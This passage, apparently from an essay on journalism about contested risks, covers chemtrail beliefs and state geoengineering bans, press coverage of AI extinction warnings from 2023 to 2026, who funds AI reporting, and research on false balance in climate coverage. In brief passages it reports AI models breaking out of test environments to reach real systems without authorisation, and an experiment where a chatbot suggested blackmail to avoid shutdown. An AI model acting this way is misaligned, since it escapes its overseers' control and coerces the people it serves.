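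Secrecy about real geoengineering projects also makes it harder to report on "chemtrails", the conspiracy theory that the white trails behind aircraft contain toxic or mind-altering chemicals sprayed on purpose. The trails are mostly ice, which forms when water vapour from the engines freezes. *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* (2025) describes a survey in which 20 percent of respondents thought it partly or completely true that the US government was already putting chemicals into the atmosphere to counteract global warming. Nearly half were unsure. Only about a third rejected the idea, so reporters cannot assume that their readers already know it is false.

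A story can avoid much of the confusion by keeping several claims apart.

| Claim | What a reporter can say |
|---|---|
| Scientists have proposed cooling the Earth with particles in the stratosphere | True |
| Private companies are raising money to develop the technology | True |
| Researchers have sprayed sea salt outdoors to test equipment | True; they did so in Alameda in 2024 |
| Ships' pollution has cooled the planet | True, but nobody intended it |
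| Airliners are secretly spraying chemicals to control the climate | There is no good evidence for this |

State bans are hard to cover because they involve both the real technology and the false belief. In 2024, Tennessee banned releasing substances to alter the weather or the intensity of sunlight, and Florida passed a similar law in 2025. White thought several of the state bills seemed driven by conspiracist thinking, and cited a *Politico* article headlined "Conspiracy Theories Fuel State Efforts to Ban Geoengineering".

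Such a headline may accurately describe the lawmakers' motives, but those motives don't determine whether a ban is wise. Many researchers who do not believe in chemtrails have signed a call to stop research on solar geoengineering. They argue that studying it makes its use more likely, and that more research would not reduce the political dangers. A reporter who treats every supporter of a ban as a conspiracy theorist would repeat the mistake newspapers made in 2020, when they treated every version of the laboratory-leak hypothesis as the same debunked claim.

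The opposite error is to report a ban as though it confirmed that the spraying was happening, when legislators can forbid something that nobody is doing. The survey paper suggests treating the belief mainly as a form of environmental concern and not only as misinformation. That is sensible advice for interviews, since someone who worries about chemicals in the air may have reasonable questions about pollution. Reporters can follow it without leaving the factual claim open. A story about a ban should state near the top what the law forbids and whether there is any evidence that someone in the state was doing it.

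## Press coverage of AI extinction warnings, 2023 to 2026

Reporters covering solar geoengineering could expect companies to defend their own technology, but AI company leaders and employees have issued some of the starkest warnings about what they are building. The press has had to decide how to interpret these warnings.

### A warning in one sentence

At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a 22-word statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Another signatory was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google that month to speak freely about the danger.

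According to Columbia Journalism Review's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023), the signatories kept the statement short because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. This helped bring them together, but it gave reporters no account of how the catastrophe would happen, when, or how likely it was. Brian Marsden's 1998 press sheet about the asteroid had at least called the chance of an impact small.

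Some outlets wrote about the signatories' motives instead. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* quoted Dylan Baker, an engineer at a research institute critical of the industry. Baker called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and said it distracted people from AI's existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the use of stolen data. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the companies were bluffing, though he added, "They mean well. Most of them." The article also included a reply from Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, who said it would be reckless to ignore either present or future harms.

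The magazine wrote under its headline that AI's leading minds had proclaimed an "extinction crisis". That phrase is not in the statement, so the magazine exaggerated the warning while accusing its signatories of hype.

The suspicion about motives was reasonable in Altman's case, since a company can look powerful and responsible by warning about its own product. But that motive does not explain why Hinton signed after giving up his job. A reporter could have separated the signatories with something to sell from those without, and asked the second group for their reasons.

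The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded by Manhattan Project veterans, ran a short and somewhat sceptical article. Its editor, John Mecklin, told Columbia Journalism Review that scientists differed significantly on whether superintelligent AI would ever exist and, if so, how soon. Readers needed to know about that disagreement more than they needed either side's theory about the other's motives.

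Other publications were more dismissive. *Big Bang, Low Bar* criticises a *Nature* editorial from that June, which said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A week later, *The Washington Post* described the danger as "purely hypothetical".

In *The media reckons with AGI*, Hashim complained that most journalists greet the idea of human-level AI with "an eyeroll and a scoff" and assume it is a marketing stunt. He compared this to the press's slow response after the climate scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about global warming in 1988. Hashim was right that a company can sincerely believe what it advertises. The comparison with climate change works less well, because climate scientists came to agree about the danger and AI researchers have not. Hashim had an interest in the matter, as he was grants director at an organisation that funds journalism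 about AI.

### A book, several resignations and a television tour

In May 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional prediction that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI.

By April 2026 the press had linked the book to violence. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a *Washington Post* report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, said that someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". The attack was a legitimate subject for coverage, but it doesn't affect whether the book's argument is sound.

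The same report described the book as explaining how superintelligent AI "could" eradicate humans, which is weaker than the claim in the title. It also said that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. This would have been useful weight-of-evidence reporting if the article had cited a survey. The 2023 survey of AI researchers would not have been enough, because its question about extinction did not cover whether the danger was imminent.

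On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social network X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, backed him and gave the estimate of more than 10 percent that appeared in headlines around the world. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported the story on the news site Axios the next morning, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

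Coxon then told Anderson Cooper on CNN on Wednesday night that he was less afraid of what AI could already do than of people using it to "make itself more intelligent", according to Zeteo. He told Bret Baier on Fox News that the technology was "basically out of science fiction", in a clip posted by The Daily Wire. In a CBS News report, he said that AI development did not look very different from *The Terminator*. These comparisons were easy to remember and mock. His answer to Cooper was more useful because it identified the step on which his prediction depends.

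In the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) gave readers facts they could check. She reported that both companies had announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and that both were preparing to sell shares to the public. But she quoted no outside expert on how far such break-ins support a prediction of extinction.

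She also wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported more than 100 million views, which is the safer description because one person can account for several views. But later in the article he referred to 100 million accounts instead.

### Speculation and mockery

After the first wave of ChatGPT stories, Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complained that the public was getting "the science-fiction version" of AI. Scribner's article explaining how AI could kill everyone is a good test of that complaint. It opened by saying that researchers "shook the world" when they "publicly acknowledged" a non-zero chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade.

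The word "acknowledge" is for facts, but this was an opinion that other researchers dispute. It was also not new, since Hinton had put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent after leaving Google. "Non-zero" is a poor substitute for "more than 10 percent" because a one-in-a-billion chance is also non-zero.

Describing the scenarios was still worthwhile, because readers cannot judge a warning without knowing how it might come true. To avoid spreading speculation, a reporter can say which steps in a scenario AI systems have already taken, as Huamani did with the break-ins, and which nobody has seen.

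The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* made clear whose estimate it was. But it gave the chance that AI "could" kill everyone, which is different from the chance that it will, and it left out Hubinger's time limit of a decade.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared Hubinger's warning to a hypothetical announcement by Boeing's head of safety, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison shows why people were alarmed. But engineers can test an aircraft's parts and study past crashes, whereas Hubinger was giving a personal judgment.

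Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, by contrast, made fun of him. Yet its first paragraph reported that Coxon would not profit if his warnings raised Anthropic's value, because he had not been there long enough to receive his shares. This was the best available answer to the suspicion that his warnings were hype, but it appeared under a mocking headline. The same detail showed that he had worked only briefly at the company he was criticising, which readers could not tell from "three years at both".

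Much the same warning had attracted far less attention before. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, and his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about a million views in two days. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64 percent said building them rapidly was not a good thing. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's audience, about a hundred times the size of Sharma's, is no evidence that he was more likely to be right. The break-ins that summer are better evidence, because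 they revealed something new about what AI systems do.

The most informative follow-up, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), reported that the scientist Paul Christiano had changed his mind. He had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that researchers would make it safe, but he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The article disclosed that he was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team. Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had rejected the warning.

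### How much coverage concerned extinction

Counts of coverage from before the stories about Coxon suggest that the press wrote about much besides extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used an AI model, GPT-4o, to pick out the 16,312 articles that mentioned a harm and to sort the harms into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

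| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Harm to society, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal harm, such as bias and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Effects on people's minds, such as relying on AI too much | 14.2% |
| Dangerous or abusive content | 8.3% |
| Extinction, loss of control and similar dangers | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

The 7.2 percent is a share of the articles that mentioned a harm. It comes to about 1,180 articles, just under 3 percent of all AI coverage in the sample. The share was higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 percent), and higher in Europe and the Middle East than elsewhere.

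These figures are approximate. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they identified, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages, so newspapers that charge readers may be underrepresented. In a check against 1,060 harms that two people had classified, GPT-4o had put about 15 percent in a plainly wrong category. The count also treats a passing remark and a front-page story alike, and it doesn't measure what readers remember, which could be one story about extinction rather than a dozen about jobs.

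In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same researchers analysed 12,385 articles that mentioned a harm, published over the same period in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. One category, which appeared in 20 percent of the American articles, combined extinction with ordinary faults such as weak safeguards. The 20 percent figure therefore does not show how much of that coverage was about AI escaping control. Within this category, American outlets on the right concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while those on the left wrote more about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break.

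João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied how *The New York Times*, the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* covered AI from June 2020 to September 2023. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their findings, all three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, but the researchers did not think the papers had simply hyped the technology. More often, journalists treated AI's arrival as inevitable and its effects as uncertain. Magalhães thought this served the big technology companies because it left little room for people who wanted to stop or reject what those companies were building. A journalist who warns of extinction can make the same assumption by asking only how dangerous superintelligence will be, and not whether anyone should build it.

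In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies covering a longer history. Most found that coverage was growing rapidly, was favourable to AI and treated it mainly as an economic subject. In a 2018 British study, nearly 60 percent of articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

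Most of this research predates ChatGPT, and none of it measured who led the coverage of extinction. But Altman, Hassabis, Leike, Coxon and Hubinger all worked for AI companies, or had just left one, when they gave their warnings. Much of the alarm came from the same industry that gave reporters most of their good news about AI.

### Do extinction stories distract readers?

Baker and the editors of *Nature* feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

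The researchers assigned people to groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Another read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results.

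As one would expect, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. "Could be chance" allows for the many comparisons the researchers made, some of which would look meaningful by luck.

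| What people rated about present harms | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| How much impact they would have (1 to 10) | −0.42 (just missed the usual cutoff) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

Only the last row supports the fear that extinction stories distract people from present harms. In May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter somewhat less, but that drop disappeared in the larger June experiment. The paper's title and its conclusion that extinction stories do not reduce concern for present harms are both a little too firm. Its results section more carefully reports no *consistent* evidence of distraction. Even so, the overall result counts against the simple claim that extinction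 stories distract people. In every group of the June experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

However, these were ratings, and a person can rate both dangers highly. An editor with one front page, or a legislator with one afternoon for a hearing, has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not establish how extinction stories affect funding, regulation and the choice of subjects for public debate. Emma Hoes worded the finding carefully, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

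In counts of news coverage through October 2024, stories about harm to society were seven times as common as stories about extinction, which is evidence against the idea that extinction had crowded them out. Nobody has published a comparable count for the weeks after Coxon's resignation.

### Who pays the reporters

In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profit organisations that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting. The reporter was paid by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which funds early-career journalists to work in established newsrooms. One of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, warns about the dangers of AI and appeared in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure, which it should have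 included from the start.

Tarbell has placed fellows at *Time*, Bloomberg, The Verge and the *Los Angeles Times*, among others. The programme offered a $50,000 stipend and a nine-month placement, according to Tarbell's own account, *The Case for Journalism on AI*. Another Tarbell donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so some of the fellows' funding comes from a man who has backed one of the companies they cover.

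The conservative press has criticised Tarbell most forcefully. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* is named after the average amount Tarbell pays per article through a separate grants programme, and calls the organisation an "influence operation". The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* points out that NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. Outside money can keep one subject well staffed while a newsroom cuts others.

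Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". The fellows answer to editors at the outlets where they work. A panel of judges scores grant applications, Tarbell's staff do not see the funded stories before publication, and each story names Tarbell as a funder. Tarbell also has its own publication, Transformer, which Hashim edits and Coefficient Giving mainly funds. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* sets out similar rules.

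These safeguards are a good answer to the charge that donors dictate stories, but a weaker one to The Dossier's best argument, that choosing whom to fund is itself a form of editorial power. Tarbell's staff make that choice when the judges disagree. But the critics have shown where the money comes from, not that it makes coverage more alarming. Tani found that some of the fellows' work was favourable to AI and some was critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. A fair test would compare fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat, but no one appears to have done this.

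Tani still thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by a group with a point of view. He disclosed that his own outlet, Semafor, had briefly hosted a fellow. He asked a specialist in non-profit media ethics for an opinion, but the specialist declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

Video creators have fewer safeguards. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California, required 60 percent of participants' output during the programme to be about AI's impact on society. That could include job losses as well as extinction, but Tarbell says it never imposes this kind of condition on content. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 video projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and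 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million.

Creators who accept sponsorship do not always agree with the sponsor. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Seeking a larger audience may distort coverage more than sponsorship does. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, released one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

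### What the companies pay for

AI companies spend heavily on the media too. Nieman Lab (2025) reported that by January 2025 OpenAI had ties to 19 publishers and journalism organisations and had agreed to fund four local newsrooms for Axios. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) describes a further $5 million for the American Journalism Project, which supports non-profit local news, plus $3 million in credits for OpenAI's technology. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI (2026) announced a programme of tools and training that began with two American journalism schools.

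Axios disclosed its own deal with OpenAI at the end of the article and said that it kept its editorial independence. Its coverage that September was not soft on the industry, and its chief executive, Jim VandeHei, co-wrote the story about Anthropic's insiders. This is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI's money buys reassuring coverage, although the most damaging quotes in that story came from employees of a rival. Readers can allow for such deals only if outlets disclose them whenever they cover the AI company involved or its competitors.

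OpenAI went further in April 2026 and bought TBPN, a daily talk show popular in Silicon Valley. Altman said he did not expect the hosts to go any easier on the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). But the show would report to Chris Lehane, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026), and TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media* added that its staff would help with OpenAI's communications and marketing. Unlike a Tarbell fellow, who answers to an editor whom the donors do not employ, TBPN's hosts now work for the company they discuss, under Lehane, who blamed "doomers" for the attack on Altman's home.

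Leading the Future, an industry-backed political fund that favours lighter regulation, has raised more than $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). That is about a hundred times what the Future of Life Institute plans to spend on videos in a year, though the fund's main purpose is to influence elections. Its non-profit arm, Build American AI, paid TikTok and Instagram influencers who did not tell viewers that their pro-industry posts were advertisements. *WIRED* uncovered this, and The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, publicised it in a press release, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). Hidden payment is worse than an awkward disclosure because viewers who don't know about it have no reason to look for a second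 opinion.

Companies can also influence coverage without paying anyone, by choosing when to announce a new model and which reporters get an interview. The British figures from 2018 suggest how often the press follows their lead. Whether an article is about a product launch or extinction, readers can therefore ask who supplied the story, what that source stands to gain, and whether anyone without a stake has checked it.

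## Whom reporters quote, and when balance misleads

A reporter who knows that a source has a stake must still decide how much room to give that source and whom to quote alongside. Most research on these choices is about climate change, because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree on the cause and researchers have measured how far they agree. When experts agree this widely, giving both sides equal treatment can leave readers thinking that the question is still open. The usual remedy is to report what most experts think, but for some tail risks nobody knows what most experts think, or even who the experts are.

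### How common false balance has been

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) searched four leading American newspapers and found 3,543 news stories from 1988 to 2002 that mentioned global warming. They sampled 636, of which 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. About 53 percent of those 340 gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural changes explained all of it. Another 35 percent gave both views but emphasised the human contribution, which was closest to what scientists were saying. Falsely balanced stories were therefore much more common than stories that emphasised doubt about the human contribution, which made up only 6 percent.

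Boykoff and Boykoff also looked at coverage of what to do about warming, and counted balance there as bias too. According to ScienceBlog, 78 percent of articles were "balanced" between cautious and urgent action, or between voluntary and compulsory measures. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepted that coverage of the science had significant problems but objected that their paper had confused scientific findings with views about what people ought to do. The objection is sound, because scientists can establish that humans are warming the planet, but a choice between a tax and a voluntary scheme also depends on costs and values. A reporter who gives several views on that choice is not misrepresenting the science.

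The 53 percent figure is also out of date. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined coverage from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of 2,662 articles that took a position on the causes of climate change, 90 percent were accurate. Just under 6 percent gave false balance, and about 4 percent denied or played down the human role. Several conservative papers, including Britain's *Daily Mail* and Canada's *National Post*, did noticeably worse than the rest.

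The two counts covered different papers and used slightly different categories, and the later one included letters and editorials, so the fall from 53 to 6 percent is not an exact measure of improvement. But it is large enough that nobody should cite the older figure to describe the press today, though McAllister and colleagues complain that researchers often do.

Counting articles does not show who appears in them. In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) compared the media visibility of 386 prominent climate contrarians and 386 highly cited climate scientists by searching about 100,000 English-language media articles for both groups.

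| Whom they compared | Where | Articles with contrarians | Articles with scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 386 in each group | All outlets | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| All 386 in each group | 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 in each group with scientific publications | All outlets | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 in each group with scientific publications | 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 |

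The paper's best-known result, that contrarians appeared in 49 percent more articles than scientists, comes from the top row. It is less surprising than it sounds, because Petersen and his co-authors took the contrarians from lists of people known for public opposition, including politicians and business people, but chose the scientists because other researchers cited their work.

In the bottom row, which is a fairer comparison, the scientists appeared 38 percent more often. That is still a small lead for a group whose work other researchers had cited 7.6 times as often. The count also doesn't distinguish an article that rebuts a contrarian from one that endorses his view.

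### What two opposing quotes do to readers

A reader who comes away from a balanced story unsure of the answer may be reasoning well. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* gives the example of an unsigned painting. A newspaper reports that one art historian thinks it is genuine and another does not, but leaves out that nearly all their colleagues consider the first historian's method unreliable. Someone who knows nothing else about the painting has good reason to suspend judgment, and the fault lies in the newspaper's omission.

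Telling readers how many experts hold each view helps less than one might expect. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers estimated the scores out of 100 that films had received on a website that combines critics' reviews. Everyone saw how many reviews of each film were good, mixed or bad. Some also read a line from the most favourable review and one from the least favourable, and knew that Koehler had picked them this way. The volunteers who read these lines distinguished less clearly between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided critics.

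The effect was small. In one experiment, people who saw only the counts scored the good films 35.4 points above the mediocre ones on average, and those who also read the quotes scored them 34.3 points above. When people had to rate each quote before scoring the film, the gap shrank more, from about 35 points to 30.5. Koehler then repeated the test with economists' opinions on public policy. People who read two opposing comments were less likely to think that economists agreed enough to guide the government, even when about nine in ten did agree.

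A plain statement of the weight of evidence may work better than a table of numbers. In *When fairness is flawed* (2022), Imundo and Rapp found that contrarian arguments made people think climate experts agreed less, even when presented alongside the expert consensus. But people who then read a statement about the weight of evidence showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the scientific view. Rapp told Northwestern University (2022) that if you remind people of the consensus, "they take that up and they use it".

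These results can both be right. Koehler compared people who saw opposing quotes with people who saw only the count, and the quotes still misled people somewhat. Imundo and Rapp found that a reminder could more than offset this kind of effect. A reporter who wants to quote a dissenter should therefore state in words, near the quote, where expert opinion stands.

Television producers sometimes try to show the weight of evidence by inviting more guests from one side. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested this in three experiments with 887 people, who watched a mock debate about vaccination against an invented disease. Some saw three supporters of vaccination debate three opponents, and others saw five supporters debate one opponent. They found no evidence that the extra supporters reduced the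 harm the opponents did to viewers' attitudes. A short text before the debate, explaining how false balance misleads, did reduce that harm. The researchers caution that the warning may work best for highly educated people, such as the university students they tested.

Newer studies suggest that it is easier to change what people think experts believe than to change people's own views. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed two experiments in which Americans saw a debunked petition claiming that 31,487 American scientists rejected man-made climate change. In the larger experiment, with 755 people, those who saw the petition estimated that 63 percent of climate scientists accepted that humans cause climate change, compared with 72 percent in the control group. Their support for action fell by only 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Both experiments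 tested a misleading petition, and a two-sided news story might have a different effect.

Logemann and colleagues also cite two German studies in which telling people about the scientific consensus improved their estimates of it but did not change their wider attitudes. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception of scientific consensus and support for vaccination* reports a similar result. A message about expert agreement raised people's estimates of it by about 10 percentage points, but the researchers could not show that this increased support for vaccines. A reporter's job is to inform people, so helping them estimate the consensus accurately is worthwhile even if their attitudes stay the same.

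*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* describes two experiments in which sceptical claims seemed truer to participants when they heard them a second time, although about nine in ten participants accepted that humans cause climate change. An article that refutes a false claim but repeats it in the headline, opening and conclusion may therefore make readers more likely to believe it.

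### When nobody can say where the experts stand

To report the weight of expert opinion, a journalist needs to know what experts think and who counts as an expert. Both are fairly clear for human-caused climate change, and both were clear enough in September 2025, when the US president warned about taking paracetamol in pregnancy. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review for clinicians, faults news stories that presented his warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. It praises a *Nature* article that quoted several independent experts on the lack of evidence that the drug causes autism.

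A list of signatures shows that some people hold a view but, unlike a survey, does not show how common that view is. The climate petition had over 31,000 names, but it did not show how many scientists disagreed with it. The 2020 statement in *The Lancet* and the 2023 statement on AI extinction had the same limitation.

Reporters covering asteroids hardly need to survey experts. Very few groups calculate impact probabilities, and they work from shared measurements, so a reporter can compare their answers. If one group gives 3 percent and another gives zero, the groups can look for the mistake. Even in 1998, when Brian Marsden was the best-known authority, a reporter would have learned more from one call to the right laboratory than from polling a hundred astronomers.

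Nearly all of the many experts in collider physics thought the machines were safe. But many of them hoped to use the results, so counting their opinions could not show whether enthusiasm had influenced them. Reporters needed either people who understood the physics and did not depend on the project, such as Adrian Kent, or an argument that outsiders could check, such as the argument based on the survival of white dwarfs.

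In disputes over virology research, the majority view can depend on which field a reporter asks. In 2012 a meeting made up mostly of flu researchers opposed removing details from the bird flu papers, although the US biosecurity board had unanimously asked for this. A reporter could have cited a real group for either "most experts oppose censorship" or "experts unanimously want the details withheld." Flu researchers know the most about the virus, but new rules would also affect their own work. Biosecurity specialists know more about misuse but may give too little weight to what the research could achieve. Naming the groups and describing how they differed would have been more accurate.

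There are thousands of AI experts, but there is no established discipline of predicting whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Machine-learning researchers know how to build the systems, which is a different skill from forecasting what society will do with them. Professional forecasters have better records on short-term political questions than on unprecedented events. Philosophers can judge whether an argument is coherent, but not how fast the technology will improve. "Most experts" could refer to any of these groups, and a journalist who uses the phrase should say which one.

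Tail risks add a difficulty that the climate research does not cover, because experts often disagree about how likely a disaster is. Suppose 97 experts put the chance at one in a million and three put it at one in ten. The average is about 0.3 percent, some 3,000 times the majority's figure, and almost all of it comes from the three. That is no reason to trust them, since they may be cranks. But a reporter who leaves them out because 97 percent disagree has assumed they are wrong without examining their case. The reporter has to look at their reasons before deciding how much room to give them.

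### Warnings from people who build the thing

CERN's physicists said the Large Hadron Collider was safe, and their laboratory needed the public to believe that. Some AI developers continue to build technology that they say could kill everyone.

Developers' warnings may be sincere, though many critics conclude that they must be marketing. Alarm can also bring regulation and lawsuits, and people who had given up their jobs or shares have issued much the same warnings. A developer may fear the technology and still build it, believing that a more careless rival would otherwise get there first. That belief is very convenient for the developer, so an interviewer should ask what would make the developer stop.

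It is just as hasty to conclude that the warnings must be sincere because they hurt the company. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a warning hurts the company, and a warning can also bring in money, as some astronomers hoped one would in 1998. Even a sincere warning may be wrong.

Readers can weigh a warning by asking how much more likely the source would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. In an invented example, a reader puts the chance of serious danger at 10 percent. The reader thinks a developer would give a warning 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 40 percent of the time if it were not, perhaps for publicity. The warning doubles the odds of danger from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the reader's estimate to about 18 percent. If the developer would have given the warning 80 percent of the time either way, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. A self-interested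 warning can therefore still be evidence, and a sincere one can be weak evidence if the source would probably have given it anyway.

The same reasoning applies to reassurance. CERN would have wanted to calm people whether the risk was zero or tiny, so its press statements were weak evidence of which was true. Its published calculations were better evidence because other physicists could check them for errors.

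Naming a source's employer may not be enough to make readers consider the source's vested interests. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) showed three groups of about 100 people short invented news stories in which a second scientist called a finding debatable. They varied the critic's field and whether the critic had a vested interest, such as working for a maker of weight-loss pills. All three groups trusted the original scientist more when the critic came from the wrong field. The group of students also took some account of vested interests, but the other two groups largely ignored them.

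Imundo and Rapp, by contrast, found that contrarians lowered readers' estimates of the consensus on climate change whether or not the contrarians had expertise. The two teams measured different things, and the articles used by van Antwerpen and colleagues were mostly about uncontroversial subjects. Still, van Antwerpen and colleagues' result suggests that reporters should say specifically what a source stands to gain or lose. "She works for an AI company" is less useful than "She owns shares that would lose value if the government adopted the ban she opposes".

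### The dispute over "The AI Doc"

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026. Its co-director Daniel Roher, an expectant father, asks many well-known people whether AI will ruin his child's future. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky; Timnit Gebru and other critics of AI's present harms; Peter Diamandis and other enthusiasts; and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

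In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused the film of false balance for placing Fei-Fei Li, "a pioneering computer scientist", next to Yudkowsky, whom she described as having written Harry Potter fan fiction. She also complained that the film opens with the most frightening predictions, barely challenges them and leaves out its interviewees' more extreme proposals. Yudkowsky, for example, has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

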